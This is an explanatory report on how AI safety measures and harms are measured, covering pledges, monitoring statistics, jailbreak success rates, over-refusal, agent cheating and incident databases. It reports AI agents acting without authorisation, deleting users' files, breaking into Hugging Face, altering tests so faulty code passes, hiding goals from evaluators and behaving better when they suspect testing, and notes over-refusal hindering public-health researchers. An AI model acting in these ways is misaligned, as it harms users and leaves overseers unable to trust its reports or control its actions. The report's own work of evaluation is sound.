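Later in 2026, Anthropic paused some training and some tests of its models' hacking skills after its agents had taken unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November, its chief executive announced that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI also held back training runs in the summer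 of 2026.

The companies stopped some work after loosening their promises to stop, so the wording of a pledge seems to be a poor guide to what a company will do. The old rule still helped outsiders by describing, however loosely, when a pause was due, so they could complain if none came. A company that pauses at its own discretion also decides when the pause ends, and nobody can show that it should have started earlier.

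### Whether companies keep their promises

The most systematic check of whether companies kept their promises covers an older set of commitments, the eight voluntary ones that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on subjects such as security and risk reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on the evidence it had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%.

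Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because the score means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Companies may have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and some of the sixteen are not mainly model developers. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

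The 53% is the share of promises for which a company has published adequate evidence, so it reflects disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score 0, while one that publishes a detailed account of security procedures its staff routinely ignore would score 1. The share of promises kept could therefore be higher or lower than 53%. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, for instance after six months.

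Claims that a safety measure is in place usually come from the developer as well. Anthropic states in its Transparency Hub that it works with outside experts to model possible threats and uses internal and external red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. A reader can reasonably conclude that red-teaming takes place, but to judge how well it works, they would also need to know which models the teams attacked, how long they had and what the company changed as a result.

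When a developer applies a safety measure can matter as much as whether it does. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing of its models related to their use by its own staff, and that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. OpenAI could truthfully report that outsiders had tested the model before release, but the testing came late for the staff who were already using the model and for any system they connected it to.

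Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a promise that outsiders can follow more easily. In February 2026, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

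This goal has a deadline and a standard of comparison, which make it much easier to assess than a promise of "robust safeguards". But Anthropic wrote the goal, ran the comparison and declared success itself. The goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the bounties in the comparison targeted the filters against biological weapons. An outside auditor would want to ask about this difference.

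### Blocked requests and banned accounts

Evidence that a safeguard operates is usually a measure of its activity, such as the number of requests blocked, the number of accounts banned or the share of agents' actions that a monitor checks. These figures are easy to produce because the software records them automatically, and they can sound impressive.

Consider a filter that receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. It catches 95% of the harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. The filter then blocks:

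- 95% of 100 harmful requests = 95
- 0.1% of 9,999,900 harmless requests = about 10,000

The filter blocks about 10,100 requests in total, of which fewer than one in a hundred is harmful. Although the filter is quite accurate by ordinary standards, most of the requests it blocks are false alarms because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones. A developer that claimed to have stopped 10,100 dangerous requests would overstate the true number about a hundredfold.

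The total number of blocked requests also barely reflects how many harmful requests arrive or what share of them the filter catches. If the number of harmful requests doubled to 200, the filter would block 95 more, raising the total by less than 1%. If the filter deteriorated and caught only half of the original 100, the total would fall by 45, or less than half a percent. But if an engineer changed the filter in a way that raised the false alarm rate to 0.2%, the total would nearly double to about 20,100, even if the filter blocked no more harmful requests. A reader who treated blocked requests as harm prevented would rank this last result as the best of the three.

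Not all of the 95 correct blocks prevent harm. As with the fraud filter, some people will switch to another chatbot, and others would never have acted on the answer.

Staff could check a random sample of blocked requests by hand. In a sample of 500, they would expect to find about five harmful ones, enough to estimate the proportion roughly. The five harmful requests that got through are much harder to find because they are among almost 10 million others. A random sample of 100,000 would have only about a 5% chance of containing even one. For harm this rare, a developer learns more about what its filter misses by testing it on known harmful requests.

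Counts of banned accounts have similar problems, and they also don't show how many people are behind the accounts. A thousand bans could mean a thousand scammers or ten scammers with a hundred accounts each. The count can rise because more criminals are using the product, because the developer has become better at finding them, or because it has started to ban people for smaller offences. It can also rise because the developer bans the same people again after they open new accounts.

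### Monitoring Anthropic's agents

The most detailed operating figures from a developer are Anthropic's, and they cover its own AI agents. As of August 2026, about 30,000 agents ran at once on its most-used internal platform. Business Today reports that an online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that an offline system also reviews the agents' activity. In August the agents made more than 1 billion decisions, and the online monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. The offline system flagged one or two of every 1,000 transcripts (records of an agent's work), and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

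Full coverage is an achievement, since a monitor can't stop actions it doesn't cover, but the claim applies only to the main platform. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among the topics of the company's August risk report. Monitoring all actions on the main platform therefore doesn't rule out gaps elsewhere, and a few unmonitored agents with wide access could matter more than thousands of closely monitored ones.

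The low block rate is harder to interpret. According to Infobae, Anthropic believes that individual agents rarely misbehave. That would explain the low rate, but so would a monitor that misses nearly all misbehavior. The table shows three hypothetical cases, each with 1 billion decisions and 21,000 blocks.

| | Good agents, strong monitor | Bad agents, weak monitor | Faultless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
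| Harmful decisions | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 0 |
| Share the monitor catches | 95% | 1% | – |
| Harmful decisions blocked | 19,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Harmless decisions blocked | 2,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| Total blocked | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Harmful decisions missed | 1,000 | 1,980,000 | 0 |

A change in the rate would be just as ambiguous. If Anthropic reported one block in 100,000 decisions next year, its agents might have become better behaved or better at avoiding the monitor, or the company might have adjusted the monitor to interrupt its engineers less often. To rule out the last explanation, Anthropic would have to publish a record of changes to the monitor along with the rate.

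A random sample of unblocked decisions could help here, because the second case involves so many misses. Among 5,000 such decisions, reviewers would expect to find about ten harmful ones in the second case and almost certainly none in the first. They would have to recognise the harm, which is difficult if an agent's work is long and technical or if the agent hides what it is doing.

Anthropic's offline system already provides this kind of second review, but the published rate at which it flags transcripts doesn't show how often the online monitor misses harmful actions. Each transcript may contain many decisions, and a flag is only a reason to investigate further. It would be more informative to report how many of the roughly 50 weekly cases were found to involve harmful actions that the online monitor had let through.

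## How well safety measures work in tests

Testers who write the harmful requests themselves know the right answer for every one, so they can count exactly how many a safeguard misses.

Efficacy is the effect of a safety measure under test conditions. Medical researchers distinguish it from effectiveness, the effect in ordinary use, partly because patients outside a trial forget to take their pills. In the fraud example, the filter's efficacy was 95%, but it stopped only 40% of real attempts. Scorecards that use test results to grade companies on harm, such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, measure efficacy rather than effectiveness.

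### Refusing the right requests

The simplest indicator is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model or its filters turn down. A model can score 100% by refusing everything, so testers also count over-refusals, harmless requests that the model refuses, such as a nurse's question about the symptoms of poisoning.

Over-refusal can make people less safe. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Claude's restrictions hindered researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company ran into the safeguards of US models when it tried to analyse the attack, and used a Chinese model instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

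On 1 December, *Toward a safer future* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced an index that combines both kinds of error in one score. The index uses five evaluations. Four are adapted from public benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule): FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to check whether models still refuse requests when attacked with common techniques.

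The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, in areas such as hacking, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the correct response is a matter of judgement. This makes comparisons between developers fairer, since few would dispute the right answers, but a model with an excellent score could still be highly manipulative.

The score is a weighted mean of two rates, the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. The choice of weight can determine which model ranks higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 94%. With equal weights, B scores 92 and A scores 84. If refusals count three times as much, both score 91, and if they count for more than that, A scores higher. With the three-to-one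 weighting, a model that refused every request would score 75.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, without safety filters. This comparison is uneven but realistic, because someone who downloads a model to do harm is unlikely to add filters.

### Attacks that succeed

Most people who want dangerous help will rephrase a request after a refusal. Testers imitate them and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful response despite the safeguards. This rate depends on the attackers as much as on the model.

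In a contest in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The organisers then built a benchmark from selected attacks. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* reports that a single try with attacks from this set succeeded in 20 to 60% of cases, depending on the model. A developer could have reported either 3.4% or 60% as the success rate of attacks on AI.

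The length of the exchange matters too. In 2026 researchers at the technology company Cisco tested 15 models with about 30,000 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could react to refusals. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
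| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| xAI Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but a model's ranking can still depend on the type of test. Nova Micro looks by far the worst in the first column but better than Gemini and Grok in the second. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had a relatively high attack success rate for single messages but the lowest of all 15 models for conversations, at about 8%.

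The Amazon results are odd, because a conversation gives the attacker more chances than a single message. If both tests had used the same requests and opening messages, no model should have done much better in conversations, so the tests probably differ in content as well as length. The samples are also small, averaging about 97 conversations per model, so the gap between Claude's 16.2% and GPT-5.4's 24.7% could be due to chance.

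Turning on Grok's reasoning mode had a larger effect than that gap, lowering the success rate of attacks in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. (Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* wrongly reports that reasoning made Grok more vulnerable.) A success rate reported without the exact settings is therefore of limited use to a business customer, who may run the same model in a different mode.

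Testers can also measure a safeguard's resistance to attack by how much it costs to break. The research nonprofit FAR.AI searched four models for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost for those two at more than $14,200.

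Cost is a helpful measure because it can be compared with an attacker's likely budget. A bored teenager may spend $58 but not $14,200, whereas a criminal gang could afford either. However, the higher figure depends on how long FAR.AI searched. Part of its search tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks per model, and even if all 1,000 fail, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.3%. FAR.AI also used publicly documented techniques, so its result doesn't cover attackers who invent their own.

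In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, since an attacker who meets a refusal can try another model. This slightly overstates the problem, because in the fraud example a quarter of the scammers the filter stopped did not switch to another chatbot. But the argument is a good reason to test all the leading models under the same conditions, as FAR.AI did with these four.

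None of these rates distinguishes a jailbreak that produces a rude poem from one that produces working malware. To address this, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026, modelled on the one security engineers use for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The system grades each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

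### Repeated attempts

Attackers rarely stop after one try, so even a low success rate can be worrying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt to get past a safeguard has an independent probability p of succeeding, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025) recounts a late 2025 finding from the International AI Safety Report, a review by an international panel of experts, that attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5 gives p = 0.067, or 6.7% per attempt. A developer could describe the same safeguard as stopping 93% of individual attempts or as failing about half the time against attackers who have ten attempts.

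The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that the computer scientist Zico Kolter co-founded, has newer figures. The tracker, which drew press coverage in early December 2026, covers 78 model releases and 17 benchmarks. For chemical weapons, the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates are 2.9% and 6.2%.

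The table applies the formula to the late-2025 finding and to the two rates for chemical weapons.

| | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |
| Late-2025 finding | 6.7% | 50% | 99.9% |

Some of the drop from 6.7% to 1.4% is probably real progress, but the size of the improvement is unknown because the figures come from different attackers, models and targets.

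The right-hand column is also less certain than it looks, because real attempts are not independent. Suppose a safeguard always lets through 7 of every 100 kinds of harmful request and always stops the other 93. The average success rate is 7%, so the formula gives a 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But someone who makes the same request ten times has only a 7% chance of succeeding, because every attempt has the same result.

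Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who can see why an attempt failed should do better on the next one. Single-message attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time. Cisco's conversations averaged 4.8 messages, so the formula predicts success in about 12% of them, but the attackers succeeded in 24.7%. Differences in test content may account for part of the gap.

Attackers also differ in skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 participants (26%) succeeded at least once, but practically all of them would have if each had sent the average of about 1,260 messages with a 2.8% chance of success each time. Some who failed may have given up after a few messages, but skill probably explains much of the difference. An average over all participants understates what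 the best of them can do.

Finally, a successful attack can be reused. The person who finds it can share it with thousands of others, whose first attempts will nearly always succeed until the developer fixes the flaw. The same attack may also work on other products. One attack from the 2025 contest succeeded 58% of the time on one Gemini model, 50% on a second and 45% on a third, according to The Decoder.

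Developers should test layered safeguards together rather than multiply their separate miss rates, because the layers may miss the same requests. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful requests and their misses are independent, 0.25% get past both. If both filters miss the same requests, 5% still get through.

Some safeguards work better in practice than the formula suggests. A developer can ban an account after a few suspicious requests, which makes a hundred attempts much harder to carry out than ten. Tests that allow attackers unlimited attempts don't measure this effect. The most informative result would be a graph of success rate against the number of attempts, with account bans in force.

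### Agents that cheat

Attack tests involve a person who wants the model to misbehave, but an agent can also misbehave during ordinary work, for example by altering a test so that faulty software passes. Researchers call this reward hacking because models often learn it in training, when they get a reward for passing a check whether or not they did the task.

Gray Swan runs agents through 25 scenarios and counts how often they cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6%. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. If a company's agents had 1,000 such chances a day, they would cheat 8 times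 at Astra's rate, 41 times at the Claude models' rate and 186 times at Gemini's.

These rates are not comparable with results from other tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of its hacking tests, according to Axios. Gray Swan reports 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI may well have reduced cheating between the two versions, but the tests also differ. Hacking tests reward agents for finding ways around obstacles, so they are likely to produce more cheating than office work does.

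Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, calls the tracker independent and reports that open models fared worst. The claim of independence needs qualifying, because Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and the four models with the lowest cheating rates are all from OpenAI. Gray Swan has an independence policy and publishes the data behind its charts, but it keeps the test items private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

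### Trials with people

A jailbreak matters much less if the answer it produces is useless to the user. In human uplift trials, researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without AI help. The difference, called uplift, is a closer proxy for harm than any score based only on a model's answers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. The first, of 76 people, could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers turned off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and then up to 39 four-hour sessions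 over eight weeks in summer 2025.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training but no scientific instructions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

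The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial found no significant difference, which is much weaker than showing that AI gives no help.

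Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group finished that task about six days earlier and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

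The results are much less dramatic than those of written tests, in which leading models had already outperformed experts on questions about laboratory work. This may be partly because novices could not tell good advice from bad. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and people who used them more did no better in the cell-growing task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

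The trial may overstate the risk because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. It may also understate the risk, since the models are now more than a year old and more practised users might have got more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

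The trial also did not test safeguards, because the classifiers were off. A third group, using the model with the classifiers on, could have tested them. Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 30% with an unprotected model and 14% with a protected one. The safeguards then remove 16 of the 20 percentage points of uplift, or 80%. A developer could report that figure instead of a refusal rate, and it would account for whether the blocked answers were useful. But with success rates as low as those in this trial, estimating it would take far more than 153 people.

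### Better scores without better safety

A model's score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave dozens of models a general capability score based on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, then compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. For many of the benchmarks, the two were closely correlated, so developers could expect higher safety scores simply from making their models more capable. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety.

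The criticism applies to some tests more than others. A more capable model may give fewer false answers, and people who rely on the model benefit whatever the cause. The organisers of the 2025 contest found little connection between a model's capabilities and its resistance to attacks. Artificial Analysis now plots its safety scores against its general intelligence scores, so readers can check the relationship.

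Cisco's 2026 report says safety benchmarks can still "conflate safety with capability", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. This confusion can also favour weak models. A model that cannot write working malware may pass a hacking test without any safeguards, then fail it after an upgrade makes it more capable.

A second problem is that developers can tune their models to known tests. Four of the five evaluations in Artificial Analysis' index are based on public benchmarks, so a developer could train its model to refuse those particular requests. If the model then refused 99% of them but only 70% of new requests on the same subjects, its published score would be 99%.

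Secret test items help, but they make the results harder to check. A tester who uses the developer's own service also has to send the items to its servers, so they do not stay entirely secret. Testers could instead write new requests for each round and publish the old ones afterwards. If a model does much better on the old requests than on the new ones, tuning to the old requests is the likely reason. Preparing for a test is not always bad. Criminals can read about FAR.AI's publicly documented attacks, so a developer that fixes the flaws behind them makes its product safer.

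Models may behave better when they suspect a test, and this is the hardest problem to solve. ARI's *AI Safety Research Highlights of 2025* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly said it was being tested in 58% of scenarios from the evaluator Apollo Research, up from 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. In another study, special training reduced signs of covert misbehaviour in two OpenAI models about thirtyfold, but some of that reduction may have come from the models recognising the tests. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said it suspected a test more often than the company's other recent models did, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

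Evaluators can roughly correct for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs and voices suspicion in 58%. If it never misbehaves when it is suspicious, all the misbehaviour falls in the other 42% of runs, where the rate is 4.8%. That would be a better forecast for real use than 2%, but still too low if the model sometimes has suspicions it does not voice. Evaluators can also make suspicion less likely by building their scenarios from records of real work. Suspicion is less of a problem for a separate filter that only sorts requests into harmful and harmless, because the filter is unlikely to treat a test request differently from a real one with the same wording.

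## Counting harm that has happened

Tests show what a safeguard can do, but only data from outside the laboratory can show how many people lost money, got hurt or died. For the developer of the fraud filter, indicators of this realised harm might look like this:

| Indicator | Example |
|---|---|
| Count | 300 frauds linked to the chatbot this month |
| Rate per unit of exposure | 1 fraud per million requests |
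| Severity | A median loss of $400 and a largest loss of $90,000 |
| Prevalence (share of a population affected) | 1 adult in 10,000 defrauded over the past year |

If incidents double while the number of users triples, the rate per user falls by a third. For example, 100 incidents among 10 million users is 10 per million, and 200 among 30 million is about 6.7 per million. The result also depends on whether exposure is measured in users or requests. If each user now sends twice as many requests as before, total requests have grown sixfold and the rate per request has fallen by two thirds, so the developer could truthfully report a fall of either one third or two thirds.

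The number of users is sometimes the wrong denominator for a rate of harm, because the people harmed may not be users. For example, most people who receive a scam message written by a chatbot have never used that chatbot. Their exposure is the number of these messages they receive, which the developer does not know.

A count also gives every incident the same weight, so each of the following two cases would add one to the total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of AI from a Stanford University institute, describes a wave of scams in which fraudsters used AI-generated videos to impersonate the Chinese actor Jin Dong. Some of his fans, mostly older women, sent money. In another case, an Australian's AI agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to give its owner the place.

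The share of organisations that have AI incidents can stay flat while the number of incidents at each affected organisation changes. In a survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

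### Two incident databases

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which it describes as an evidence base for policymakers. Stanford HAI compares the two.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| How it finds events | People submit reports, many of them from journalists | Software searches the news in many languages |
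| How it admits them | Human editors check that AI played a large enough part | Software labels them |
| Latest figures | 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 | 435 incidents in January 2026, a record |
| Known bias | Favours English-language media and prominent cases | Misses whatever the news does not cover |

Both series have risen steeply. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, and its total grew by 55% in 2025. The OECD's January figure was high even by recent standards, since the six-month average was 326.

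That average is about eleven times the AI Incident Database's monthly average for 2025. Both databases draw on the same real-world events, so most of the gap must come from differences in their search methods and inclusion criteria. Neither total is an estimate of how many incidents occurred.

The AI Incident Database's total includes near misses as well as realised harm. The database's editors add older cases as they find them, which changes the totals for past years. By September 2026 the entry numbers on its *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page had reached 1697, but an entry number is not a verified count of incidents.

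Entry 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reading system to track a woman he was seeing. The case is serious but has nothing to do with how safely OpenAI or Anthropic runs its models. Anyone assessing a particular developer must first pick out the relevant entries, but many reports do not name the model involved.

### From a news story to an entry

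The OECD's software groups news articles about the same event, writes a summary, and labels the event an incident (actual harm) or a hazard (plausible harm), with an explanation for the label. Articles that mainly provide background get a third label, "complementary information".

For example, several software developers reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* classes this as an incident under the definition because an AI system's malfunction had directly caused people to lose data. The entry counts as one incident regardless of how many people lost files.

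The OECD gave a different label, "hazard", to *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, its entry on a September 2025 study. The two organisations had found that advanced models sometimes hid their goals and tried to avoid detection in tests. Nobody had been harmed, but harm was plausible if models behaved this way in real use.

The labels on the individual articles about that study were less consistent. Most were labelled "hazard", but a TechCrunch article was labelled a hazard on TechCrunch's own site and complementary information under the same headline on Yahoo Finance. The software labelled an article from the Indian outlet MediaNama an incident, on the grounds that the deception had already taken place. If the whole entry had received that label, a laboratory finding would have been counted as harm in the statistics.

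The hazard test can also admit events that are far from any harm. In August 2026 the monitor listed OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Preparedness team, which had watched for catastrophic risks. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) justifies the listing on the grounds that less dedicated oversight plausibly makes future incidents more likely. That may well be true, but a reorganisation is a change in safety effort, and a reader who added hazards to incidents would count it as harm.

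News reports rarely contain what an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore proposes a list of information that developers should keep and give to investigators on request. The list includes an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. In the case of the deleted files, such records could show whether the model misunderstood an instruction or ignored it.

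### Why counts mislead

Press attention can raise a count without any change in harm. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, collects posts on the social network X in which people describe AI systems that deceive them or escape their control. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which gave people a reason to look for similar behaviour and post about it.

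June may also have been unusually quiet. The observatory had recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026 so far. If that total includes all of July, the first six months averaged more than 200 cases a month, compared with roughly 150 to 160 in June. July's count would then be about 40% above that average, a much smaller rise than the headline figure.

The observatory thinks its total is too low because it counts a case only if somebody notices it, sees that it matters and posts about it on X. Most of the posts came from software developers. A total can therefore be far too low and still exaggerate the increase in cases.

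Growth in use has a similar effect. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from about 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025, while the AI Incident Database's yearly total grew by 55%. If use of all AI systems grew at a similar pace, recorded incidents fell relative to use. The comparison is rough, because the database also covers licence-plate readers and other systems whose use may have grown much more slowly.

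Better detection can make an improvement look like a deterioration. Suppose a developer's chatbot contributes to 1,000 frauds in a year and the company detects 10% of them, or 100. The next year there are only 600 frauds, but a new team detects 30% of them, or 180. The count has risen by 80% even though the harm has fallen by 40%. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluations. The company will therefore probably find more misbehaviour even if its models behave no worse.

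Duplicates are a particular problem in merged databases. The register ai-incidents.eu opened with 25,824 records from seven collections, including the two described above. Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* cautions that several of these records may describe the same event and that nobody has independently confirmed them all.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a tracker of cyberattacks in which criminals used or probably used AI, handles these problems more openly than most. It lists 27 attacks for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Its maintainers grade the evidence for each attack and warn that they count what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened". Of the 289 attacks since 2023, 201 have only one independent publisher as a source. The reports name the AI model in only 119 cases, so nobody could assign the other 170 to a developer.

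A lot of harm never reaches these lists. People who fall for a romance scam may be too ashamed to tell anyone, and when a faulty program rejects a job application, the applicant will usually not know that AI was involved.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and release them. They later take a second catch and see what share of it carries a mark. The method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate the total number of incidents from two incomplete lists:

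estimated total = (incidents in list A × incidents in list B) ÷ incidents in both

Suppose database A contains 200 incidents, database B contains 300, and 60 appear in both. B then contains 30% of A's incidents. If B also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 1,000. The two databases together contain 440 different incidents (200 + 300 − 60), so another 560 would be in neither.

This works only if the two databases find incidents independently, meaning that an incident in A is no more likely than any other to be in B. Databases that rely on the same newspapers do not meet this condition. If 5,000 incidents happened and the press covered 1,000 of them, A might record 20% of the covered incidents and B, independently, 30%. They would again hold 200 and 300 incidents and share 60, and the formula would again give 1,000. That estimate is correct for the incidents in the news but omits the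 other 4,000.

The estimate would be lower still if both databases were more likely to include the most prominent stories, because they would then share more incidents. With 120 shared incidents instead of 60, it drops to 500. But if the researchers recognise only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the databases describe them in different languages, the estimate rises to 1,500.

A better second list would come from somewhere other than the press, such as banks' records of fraud complaints. These would not be fully independent of news reports, since a victim who complains to a bank may also be more likely to talk to a reporter. But comparing them with a news database would still show what share of the banks' cases the press had missed.

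### OpenAI's published cases

Developers have records that journalists do not, and in September 2026 OpenAI started to publish cases from its own records systematically. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of misalignment, which is behaviour that the developer did not intend. By 16 October it had published 19 reports. Most of the cases date from May or June, with the earliest from January and the latest from 6 October. OpenAI discovered many of the cases only months after they happened.

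In its reports, OpenAI gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety, according to *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (IT-Online, 2026). These criteria suit researchers who want to learn how models go wrong, but not anyone who wants to know how much harm occurs, because the hundredth case of a familiar problem is unlikely to qualify even if it did more damage than the first. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

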